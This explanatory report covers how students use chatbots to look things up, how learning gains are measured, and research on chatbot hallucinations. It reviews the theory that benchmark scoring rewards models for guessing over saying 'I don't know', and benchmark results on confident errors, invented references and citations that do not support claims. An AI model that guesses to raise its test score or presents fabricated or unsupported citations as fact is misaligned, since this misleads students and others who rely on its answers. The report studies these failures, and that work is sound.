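# Chatbots as a source of information for students: effects on learning and the risk of confident errors

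## How students use chatbots to look things up, and how learning is measured

School and university students now ask chatbots many of the questions they once took to search engines, textbooks and teachers. A chatbot is a product that people talk to in ordinary language; the best known are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A large language model (LLM) writes the chatbot's answers. An LLM is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and builds an answer piece by piece, each a likely continuation of what came before. Some chatbots can search the web before they answer. A teacher or university can also set up a course chatbot, which serves one course and usually has the course documents attached.

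A student who relies on such answers may come to believe a false one, or may learn less from a true one than from an hour with the textbook. People often confuse these two problems. More accurate models help with false answers, but they do not obviously help a student who copies down a true answer and soon forgets it.

An LLM working without web search uses the question and a huge set of numerical settings learned in training to calculate how probable each possible next piece of text is. It doesn't look up facts in a table. If someone asks when the Thirty Years' War ended, "1648" is by far the most probable piece after "The war ended in", because the training text made that connection many times. The program adds "1648" and repeats the calculation on the longer text. It does the same for a question about an obscure skirmish, and may produce a plausible year even if the training text never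 mentioned the skirmish.

A hallucination is a statement or reference with no support in fact or in the sources available to the model. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (Terzimehić, Bühler and Kasneci, 2025) uses a common division into factual hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, and faithfulness hallucinations, which depart from the user's instructions or contradict another part of the same answer. For example, if a student asks for the causes of the war listed in chapter 3 and the chatbot gives one that the chapter does not contain, that is a faithfulness hallucination, even if historians would accept the cause. A confident error is a wrong or unsupported answer that carries no sign of doubt, where "confident" describes only the wording.

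### Looking something up, being tutored, having the work done

A biology student stuck on osmosis could use a chatbot in three ways. She could look something up by asking what osmosis is. She could use it as a tutor by having it quiz her on what happens to a red blood cell in pure water and why, then trying again after it responds to her guess. Or she could paste in a worksheet question and hand in the chatbot's answer. She does most of the thinking when she is tutored and almost none when she hands in the chatbot's work. Looking something up falls between the two, because how much she thinks depends largely on what she does with the answer.

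Terzimehić and colleagues point out that a search engine leaves learners to sift and interpret several sources, whereas an LLM can answer their specific question and adapt the explanation to what they already know. Sifting through sources is tedious, but it is also when students tend to notice that two sources disagree.

### How many students do it, and for what

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025 (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). The most common use of chatbots was searching for information, which 57% had done, while 54% had used one for help with schoolwork. Much of the schoolwork use was light, with 10% of teenagers doing all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, 21% some of it and 23% a little. Researching a topic was among the most common school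 tasks, at 48% according to CSBA's *A top reason teens are using AI chatbots is homework help*, compared with 35% for help with editing their own writing.

These numbers have changed quickly and have probably changed since. In 2024, Pew found that 26% of teens used ChatGPT for schoolwork, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). That survey question covered only ChatGPT, so part of the increase since then comes from the wording. The research organisation RAND provides a cleaner comparison because it asked a panel of middle school, high school and college students the same question in May and December 2025. Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026) reports that the share using AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% between the two surveys. Most of the increase came from middle and high school students, while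 college students' use held roughly steady, according to eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026).

Students' use of AI for schoolwork also varies with family income. Diliberti (2026) reports in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More* that higher-income American parents use AI more than lower-income parents and encourage their teenagers to use it more, which contributes to this gap.

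Stephenson and Armstrong (2026), in *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, polled 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, and found that 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The most common use was having a concept explained (61%). About half had used AI to summarise an article and 36% to search the internet, while 12% had put AI-written text straight into an assignment, up from 3% two years before. The pollsters also asked how students balance AI against traditional sources (web pages, textbooks, lecture notes and course materials). About a third (34%) leaned towards traditional sources, 29% used both equally and 37% leaned towards AI. Only 8% mostly used AI and rarely used anything else.

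The most recent figures for American undergraduates come from Dartmouth College (2026), which surveyed 1,003 students at colleges around the country in September 2026. Again, 61% said they used AI to explain difficult concepts. Only 11% said they used it to find answers to problem sets, and 8% said they copied and pasted AI text with little editing. When the survey asked about their peers, these last two figures were 49% and 50%.

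The 49% is the share of students who think their peers take shortcuts, not an estimate of how many peers do, and many of those students may be thinking of the same classmate. The gap therefore doesn't show that students under-report their own shortcuts, though perhaps they do. Other evidence suggests that shortcuts are more common than the 11% indicates. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) describes a University of Southern California study in which most students used tools like ChatGPT to shortcut assignments unless their professors steered them towards something more thoughtful. Education Week's (2026) first takeaway from a survey of 1,017 teenagers, run for the nonprofit Common Sense Media in April and May 2026, was that teenagers use AI to get direct answers to homework.

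In *Impacts of AI in Higher Education*, the working paper behind the Dartmouth figures, Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon (2026) sort students' uses into those likely to help learning, such as generating practice quizzes, and those likely to harm it, such as pasting in answers with little or no reflection. This sorting is a sensible judgement, but no survey of this kind tests what students learned. Self-reports also depend on students' memory and honesty. That is one reason to value the logs of course chatbots, which researchers can use to count requests for information.

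### People who worry about errors ask anyway

Many students know that chatbots make mistakes. In the UK poll, 35% said false results or hallucinations made them less likely to use AI for their studies, down from 51% a year earlier. The drop could mean that the tools had become more accurate or that students had got used to them, but the poll doesn't show which.

Terzimehić and colleagues studied the same worry among people learning outside formal teaching. In February 2025 they recruited 776 adults in Germany through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Their average age was about 32, and 678 of them used LLMs for everyday learning (the paper gives this as 88% in most places and 87% in one). These learners most often asked for explanations (about 70%), followed by facts (63%) and step-by-step instructions (61%), and 84% named instant access to information as a benefit.

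When asked about difficulties, 68% of the learners picked misinformation, the most common choice on the list. Yet 301 learners, or 44% of the total, both expressed concern about misinformation and used LLMs to verify information. The authors call this a paradox and suggest that people are trading accuracy for convenience.

That may be right, but the finding has less worrying interpretations. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a claim on social media is true may be doing better than someone who asks nobody. "Verify" may also be too strong a word for some of what these people did, since the paper elsewhere describes the task as retrieving factual information, which is just looking things up. The worrying case is a learner who doubts a chatbot's answer and asks the same chatbot to check it. The survey does not show how common that is, but it does show that 89% of the learners mostly used LLMs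 alone, so often nobody else was there to question the answer.

The participants were fluent English speakers in Germany who take online surveys for money, and the recruitment text mentioned LLMs, so the 88% is not a reliable estimate for adults in general. Models have also improved considerably since early 2025.

### From the question to what the student remembers

When a student asks a chatbot a question, it produces an answer and may cite sources. The student then accepts the answer or checks it, and may remember some of it later.

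Checking here means verification, or comparing an answer with another source. Asking the chatbot "are you sure?" does not count. Nobody can verify everything, so a sensible student aims for calibrated trust, which means trusting a source more on the kinds of question it gets right more often. If Mara's chatbot is nearly always right about textbook biology but often wrong about what her lecturer said in week 5, she should accept its biology answers and look up the lecture.

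Some made-up numbers show how the stages combine. Suppose Mara asks a chatbot 100 questions in a term and gets 10 wrong answers. She catches 2 of these and accepts the other 8. By the exam she remembers half of what she accepted, which is 4 wrong answers and 45 correct ones. If she would have remembered 60 of the 90 correct answers after finding them in a textbook, then using the chatbot left her with 15 fewer true facts and 4 false beliefs. The larger loss came from remembering fewer of the correct answers.

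Other numbers could reverse this result. If Mara remembers chatbot answers as well as she remembers the textbook, she no longer loses true facts, though she still picks up false beliefs. The chatbot also saves her hours that she might put to good use. Its error rate alone is a poor guide to what she ends up knowing, because it describes only the first stage and the later stages matter too.

### Measuring what a student has learned

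On Monday Mara takes a biology test with the chatbot open and scores 85 out of 100. A week later she takes a similar test without it and scores 60. The 85 is her assisted performance, meaning how well she does with the chatbot. The 60 reflects her learning, meaning what she can do later without it.

The 25-point gap between Mara's two scores does not show whether the chatbot harmed her learning. That depends on how she would have done on the second test had she studied some other way. Nobody can observe that for one person, so researchers compare groups. They assign similar students at random to study with or without a chatbot, then test everyone without it. If the chatbot group averages 60 and the textbook group 64, the chatbot lowered scores by four points; if the textbook group averages 56, it raised them by four. Mara's assisted score of 85 would be the same in both cases, so assisted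 scores are a poor guide to learning.

Asking students does not establish whether chatbots help them learn, either. Among the German learners, 88% felt that LLMs had improved their learning or productivity, but nobody tested this. Course grades are a mixed measure of learning, because they often include both homework done with a chatbot at hand and exams taken without one.

Tests differ in length and difficulty, so a point on one is not worth a point on another. Researchers therefore express effects in standard deviations (SD). The SD measures how widely scores spread around their average; formally, it is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. The size of an effect is then

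effect = (average of the chatbot group − average of the comparison group) ÷ SD.

Suppose Mara scores 60 on her second test, where the class average is 60 and the SD is 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.2 SD, or 2 points, would lift her from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. An improvement of 0.4 SD would take her to about the 66th. A weakness of this unit is that it depends on which students are in the class. In a selective class where scores spread half as widely, the same 2 points would count as 0.4 SD.

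One more distinction matters whenever a school or university hands out a tool. Suppose Mara's university offers a course chatbot to 100 students chosen by lottery and not to another 100. Only 25 of those with the offer ever open it, and for these 25 it raises scores by 0.4 SD. The average across all 100 then rises by only 0.1 SD:

effect of access = share who use the tool × effect of use = 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1.

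The effect of access is the difference in scores between all students who were offered the tool and all students who weren't, whether or not they used it. A university needs to know this effect before it pays for a licence, but Mara, who is deciding whether to use the tool tonight, would rather know the effect of use. Dividing the effect of access by the share of students who used the tool gives the effect of use (0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4), but only if the offer doesn't affect students who ignore it and nobody in the other group gets the tool. Comparing the 25 users with the 75 students who never opened it can mislead, because the users may be keener or more desperate and would have scored differently anyway.

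The usage figures further complicate such trials. When 94% of undergraduates already use AI for assessed work, as in the UK poll, most of the 100 students who lost the lottery still have ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Unless the researchers can stop them from using it, the trial measures what a course chatbot adds to the ones students already use.

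## Why chatbots give wrong answers with confidence, and how often

### How a fluent false sentence comes about

Suppose Mara asks a chatbot without web search for Albert Einstein's birthday, and then for the birthday of a little-known botanist. Einstein's date, like the end of the Thirty Years' War, appeared many times in the model's training data. The botanist's date is like the year of the obscure skirmish, so the model spreads its probability thinly over hundreds of dates, and the chatbot still gives one of them. Chatbots usually choose each piece of text at random, favoring likelier pieces, so asking again may produce a different date.

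Mara sees two well-formed sentences and cannot tell that the model put 99% of its probability on a single date in one case and less than 1% on each of 365 dates in the other. The model learned spelling, grammar and the usual form of an answer from nearly every page of its training text, but getting the date right depends on a single fact that may have appeared there once or not at all. A person who can talk fluently about osmosis for five minutes has usually studied it, but a chatbot is just as fluent whether or not it has learned the facts.

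In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in the autumn. They also asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation. Each gave a different title, along with a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

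Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They trace such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a huge body of text. In post-training, developers turn this base model into one that answers questions helpfully.

It would be natural to blame pretraining errors on mistakes in the text. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model would make errors even if every sentence in its training text were true. They start from an easier task than writing, which is sorting. Mix true statements from the text with an equal number of random false ones and try to tell them apart. Any language model can do this job after a fashion, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts badly must be giving too much probability to false statements, which means it will also write them. In symbols,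 roughly:

share of output that is wrong ≥ 2 × share of statements sorted wrongly − (number of right answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the text it learned from. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because otherwise scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the fit. For the botanist there is one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information can only guess whether a statement is right, so it sorts half the statements wrongly. If δ is zero, it will then give a wrong date at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364 of the time, or 99.7%, which is the same rate as picking dates at random.

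To estimate how many facts are like the botanist's birthday, Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The facts that appear once indicate how many others don't appear at all, and aren't necessarily the ones the model gets wrong.

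Hallucination is still avoidable. The paper gives the example of a program that answers from a list of questions and answers, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would be poor at imitating human writing, which is the goal of pretraining.

Some of this theory also defines "true" narrowly. *Innovation* (2026), a later theoretical paper, notes that in the framework Kalai and Vempala published in 2024, a fact is a statement that belongs to the kind of text the model learned from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates when it writes something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if the statement is true, but not when it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. A biology student would count only the repeated mistake as an error. Kalai and colleagues treat repeated mistakes as a separate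 cause of error, which post-training partly corrects, at least for common misconceptions.

Some errors are not caused by missing facts. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives text in chunks of several letters, which makes counting letters difficult. A related model that works through problems step by step spelled out the word and correctly answered 1.

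### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

A chatbot that lacks the botanist's date could answer "I don't know". Post-training ought to encourage such abstention, but Kalai and colleagues blame benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare their models, for discouraging it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, as many school exams do.

Suppose a model reliably answers 60 of 100 test questions correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. If the test gives a point for each right answer and no penalty for wrong ones, the model scores 60 by abstaining on those 40 and about 70 by guessing. Guessing therefore earns a higher rank, even though the roughly 30 wrong answers would mislead people. Guessing raises the expected score as long as the chance of being right isn't zero.

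The authors' remedy is to charge for mistakes. The instructions would name a confidence level t and tell the model to answer only if it is more confident than that. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5 a mistake costs 1 point, at t = 0.75 it costs 3 and at t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The paper prints 2 for the middle case, but its own formula gives 3.) With t = 0.75, the model that guesses on its 40 doubtful questions gains 10 points and loses 90, which leaves it with −20. The model that abstains keeps its 60.

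Stating the confidence threshold t matters because no single level suits every purpose. A student brainstorming essay topics may welcome a guess that is right half the time, but one looking up a drug dose should not. Some exams for humans use similar scoring. The American SAT used to deduct marks for wrong answers, and several Indian entrance exams do or have done so.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but it is less certain that benchmark scoring is the main reason chatbots guess. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. They also reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers, but matched less well afterwards. That fits the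 argument, but it would also fit if the people who rate answers preferred a chatbot that sounds sure of itself. The paper does not include a direct test, which would train one model with penalties for wrong answers and another without.

One prominent ranking has since moved in the direction the paper recommended. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes an overall index of model ability. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, 10% of the index now depends on the share of hard factual questions a model gets right, and another 5% on how rarely it gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one. The guessing model above would earn 7 of those 15 points, all for accuracy. The abstaining model would earn 11, with 6 for accuracy and 5 for avoiding wrong answers.

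### Counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Those factual questions come from a benchmark that Artificial Analysis built to separate knowledge from guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its first version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. An AI program wrote the questions from authoritative sources and discarded those that were ambiguous or too easy. For one question, the model must give the heating value of a type of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. The models work without web search and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong.

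Another model grades each answer as correct (c), partly correct (p), incorrect (i) or abstained (a). Three measures follow:

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a).

Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly. The index, which Artificial Analysis now calls the net score, adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer. This is the penalty scheme of Kalai and colleagues with t = 0.5.

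Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 36 wrong, and abstains on 4. A second gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on 40. The first is more accurate, at 60% against 50%. But of the 40 questions it didn't get right, it answered 36 wrongly instead of abstaining, a hallucination rate of 90%. The second model's rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. The index, which is right answers minus wrong ones, is 24 for the first model and 40 for the second. A student who switched from the second model to the first would get 10 more right answers and 26 more wrong ones.

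Real models differ in the same way. The table gives results per 100 questions, some of them calculated from the published scores. Rows may not add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 46 |
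| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 54 |

The 2026 rows come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a revised set of 3,000 questions introduced in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy of any model listed, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest index. Per 100 questions, Fable gave about nine more right answers than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Carbon would therefore be safer for a student who checks nothing, though one who checks every answer might reasonably prefer Fable.

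Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. That alone doesn't make it the most useful, since a model that never answered a question would have a rate of 0%. Such a model would also have an index of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025.

Scores on the index have risen quickly since November 2025, when only three models scored above zero and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview later reached 33 on the same questions, according to Artificial Analysis. The leader's score of 54 came after the company had removed questions that most models could answer. Because that change lowered most models' scores, the real improvement is probably larger than the difference in scores.

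### Longer answers, follow-up questions and web search

Students more often want a paragraph of explanation, perhaps with sources, than a number to one decimal place, and they then ask something else. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a test closer to this kind of use, with 950 starting questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second model plays the user and asks follow-up questions until the chatbot has given three answers.

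The chatbot must cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming. An automated judge then picks out individual claims, fetches the cited source and checks whether it exists and supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, one model cited a real paper about a set of test questions and wrote that they covered time-sensitive knowledge, although the questions were meant to have answers that don't change over time. For programming, the judge looks for commands or functions that don't exist, and one is enough to fail the whole answer.

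These are the hallucination rates for two leading models of late 2025, with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research papers | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
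| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search greatly reduced errors on research papers and medical guidelines. It didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases or Opus on programming, where error rates rose slightly. With search, most of the remaining failures on research papers involved real sources that didn't support the claim. Fan and colleagues suggest that one reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. Kalai and colleagues add that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

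A claim can fail this test and still be true. If a chatbot correctly explains how a statistical method works but attributes the explanation to the wrong paper, the judge counts that as a hallucination. The error matters much less to a student trying to understand the method than to one writing a bibliography. The judge is also fallible. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 93% of the time.

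Follow-up questions made answers less accurate wherever the models had to cite sources. A model bases each new answer on the whole conversation, including its own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers reappeared in later ones. In programming, answers became more accurate after follow-up questions, apparently because those conversations moved from a broad request to a specific fix. The repeated errors give students a reason to start a new conversation after spotting a mistake, though Fan and colleagues didn't test whether that helps.

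They also ran a smaller experiment, with 350 short questions, to find out when models abstain. Some questions were about obscure but real artworks and research papers, and others were about ones the researchers had made up. Models tended to abstain on the made-up items and hallucinate about the real ones. The researchers suspect that an invented title has left no trace in the training text, while a little-read paper has left a faint one, enough to prompt an answer. If so, asking a chatbot about something fictional is a poor way to test its honesty. Mara might ask about an invented enzyme, see the chatbot abstain and wrongly conclude that it would also abstain on the minor enzyme in her coursework.

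### The same questions every day for ten weeks

Both benchmarks use questions that most people would never ask. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a 2026 test of leading chatbots on more ordinary questions, run by fact checkers and data scientists at the British charity Full Fact. They asked the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Some were simple factual questions, and others were about contested public issues, such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They assessed the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and balance on civic questions.

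The chatbots gave reliable, accurate answers to many of the questions, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a trial the charity ran earlier in the year, in which chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims. The two exercises used different questions, so they don't show that chatbots improved in between.

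The remaining errors followed a pattern. Chatbots sometimes presented an old figure or policy as current. Models are prone to this because they learn from text in which a rule that stood for ten years appears far more often than the one that replaced it last spring. Several chatbots also gave a single answer where England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have different rules. A pupil in Glasgow who asks what university costs in the UK could get an answer that is correct for England but not for Scotland.

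Both kinds of error are hard to spot because the statement was once true or is true somewhere else. A student who checks it against an old web page or an English one will find that the two match.

Answers were inconsistent in a handful of cases, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer altogether. Two students who ask the same question a day apart may therefore get different answers, and neither will know unless they compare. The exercise used only 22 questions, mostly about British public life, so it is better evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots make than of how often a biology student will encounter one.

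### Why none of these figures is a student's error rate

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answered correctly, so it is higher than the share of all questions answered wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 69%, but it answered 68% of all questions correctly and about 22% wrongly. A model that answered 95 of 100 questions correctly and the other five wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

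Even the 22% applies only to questions chosen to be hard. Jackson and colleagues aimed for questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were difficult enough. The company removes questions that become easy as models improve. Chatbots will therefore keep making plenty of errors on the benchmark however good they become, which makes it useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often Mara is misled.

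Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions, even within a single family of models. Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models without web search on LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics. On their own test, GPT-5 Thinking had a rate of 65%, also without search.

The questions students ask also vary. In the UK poll of undergraduates, the most common use of AI was to explain a concept, and most concepts in an undergraduate course appear in thousands of textbooks and web pages. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 1% of textbook questions and 40% of obscure ones. In her first year, Mara asks 90 textbook questions and 10 obscure ones, and gets about five wrong answers (0.9 + 4). In her final year, while writing a dissertation, she asks 40 textbook questions and 60 obscure ones, and gets about 24 wrong answers (0.4 + 24). The chatbot is no worse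 at either kind of question, but she may still trust it as much as she did when it was nearly always right.

The error rate also depends on whether it is measured per claim or per answer. If each claim has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer that makes ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error.

Students' questions can also be harder than a benchmark's because they are ambiguous. Students type half a sentence and leave out which country, textbook or definition they mean, whereas benchmark designers remove such ambiguity. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A grader who saw only the question and the answer would not mark that as an error. Finding out how often students get wrong answers therefore requires collecting the questions they typed and grading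 the replies with the course in mind, as some teams that run course chatbots have done.

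## What references and course materials fix, and what they leave wrong

Asking a chatbot for a reference may not protect a student from a confident error. Suppose they ask which paper showed that red blood cells burst in pure water. The chatbot may name a paper that doesn't exist, or name a real one but get the year or the co-authors wrong. It may also cite a real paper correctly, but one that is about plant cells and never mentions blood.

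A library search exposes an invented paper in a minute or so, and usually supplies the correct details for a real one. But Mara has to open a paper to discover that it is about plant cells, and many people won't do that. Melumad (2025) reports in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* that learners who got web links beside a chatbot's summary weren't motivated to follow them.

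### Papers that nobody wrote

Early chatbots often invented references. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist.

In November 2025, news reports made the more alarming claim that nearly two-thirds of AI-generated references were invented or faulty. The figure came from *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* (Linardon, Jarman and colleagues, 2025), which tested only one model, GPT-4o, in June of that year. The model wrote six literature reviews on three mental disorders, with 176 references in total. Of these, 35 (20%) did not exist, and 64 of the 141 real ones contained at least one error. Together, that is 99 of the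 176 references (56%), so "more than half" would have been a better summary than "nearly two-thirds".

GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on depression, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, two conditions that researchers have studied much less. Many of the fabricated references came with a DOI, the permanent code that identifies a paper online. Of 33 such DOIs, 21 led to a real paper about something else, so a working link doesn't show that the reference exists.

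Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which models without web search had to supply the reference removed from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers. The 26 models were released between 2023 and 2026, and 55% of their responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four large indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the figure was 35%. The task may have been unusually hard, because the reference removed from 50 of the passages was itself invented.

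Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invented references, at 10% of responses, but it declined to answer 52% of the time. When it did answer, it invented 21% of its references. A model that can't look anything up is right to decline, but only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so in more than 3% of responses.

A chatbot's references are more likely to be invented if they carry recent dates. *GhostCite* (2026) reports that 28% of the references models dated to 2000 were invented, against 99% of those they dated to 2025. A model has seen few papers from the months before its training ended and none from after. Lecturers often ask for sources from the last five years, so students need references from the period in which a chatbot without search is least reliable. *GhostCite* also found that real references recurred more often than invented ones when requests were repeated. A reference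 that doesn't recur when a student asks again is therefore more likely to be invented, although one that does may still be false.

Web search removes most of this problem, because the model can copy a title from a page instead of composing one. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five tools with search to find every article that mentions the Spanish plume, a weather pattern behind severe storms in western Europe. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5, and every article they named exists. A sixth tool, Google's NotebookLM, named one article that doesn't exist, but the researchers didn't score that search because it had drawn on their own public dataset.

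The tools' main problem was that they missed articles. An earlier manual review had found 102, and the best tool found 42 of them. When the researchers logged in through their university library, that tool found 82, and another went from 15 to 79. A student whose chatbot has no such login may get a list of real references that leaves out most of the relevant articles.

Chatbots also still invent web links. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested ten systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and classed between 3% and 13% of their links as invented, meaning that the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. A deep research agent, a system that runs many searches and then writes a long report, had the highest rate. When the researchers gave three models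 a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell below 1%.

The picture looks better in ordinary use. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people from four chatbots, and found that only 1–2% of cited links were invented. But a chatbot that can search doesn't always do so. Given the same 1,000 questions, GPT-5.3 searched the web for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Mara may therefore believe that the chatbot looked up a reference when it produced it from memory.

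### Right paper, wrong details

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, all with web search, the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference. The models got 84% of individual details right, such as the year, journal and page numbers. But a reference has up to nine details, and only 51% of references were completely correct. More than half of the errors were omissions, and the models made up 1.8% of the details.

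The models got 93% of details right for highly cited papers but 65% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Accuracy on page numbers fell from 93% to 41%. If the models had simply copied what they found online, they should have done about equally well on famous and obscure papers, so they evidently still relied on memory, or searched less successfully when they had no memorized details to start from.

Topaz and colleagues found that models without search often named a real paper and its real first author but invented the other authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers in 78% and 77% of responses, respectively. Of those papers, Opus gave the right authors for 79% and Sonnet for only 29%.

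These mistakes can lose a student marks or make a marker doubt that the paper exists, but they won't teach the student false biology. They are also the easiest to fix, since publishers' databases hold the correct record. When Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their references against such records, the share with no errors rose from 51% to 78%. Mara can do the same by finding the paper in her library catalogue and copying the reference from there.

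### Real papers that don't support the answer

The most persistent failure is citing a real source that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models searched the web and wrote reports with references. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the cited page supported the claim in only 39% of cases for the worst of these models, GPT-5 Mini, and 77% for the best, Claude Opus 4.5.

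Those figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The researchers' software applied a reference at the end of a passage to every earlier sentence in the passage that had no reference of its own, including sentences the reference may not have been meant to support. Another model judged whether the sources supported the claims, and it failed a claim even if the source was merely unclear. Still, other studies have found the same weakness. Fan and colleagues found it when they tested models with search on research papers, and *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports citation accuracy of 40–80% for AI search engines and deep research tools.

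More searching made the models' citations less reliable. Onweller and colleagues varied how many tool calls two models could make before answering. When the limit rose from 2 calls to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers suspect that a model that has retrieved many pages mixes up which fact came from which. Each reference in a long report with 100 of them may therefore deserve less trust than each reference in a paragraph with two, even though the report looks more thorough.

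A source can also support only part of a claim. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examines 4,649 real citations that three models gave when answering open questions in biomedicine. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37% of cases, partly supported it in 47%, and was the wrong paper altogether in 16%. When a different model did the judging, the share of wrong papers was 11%.

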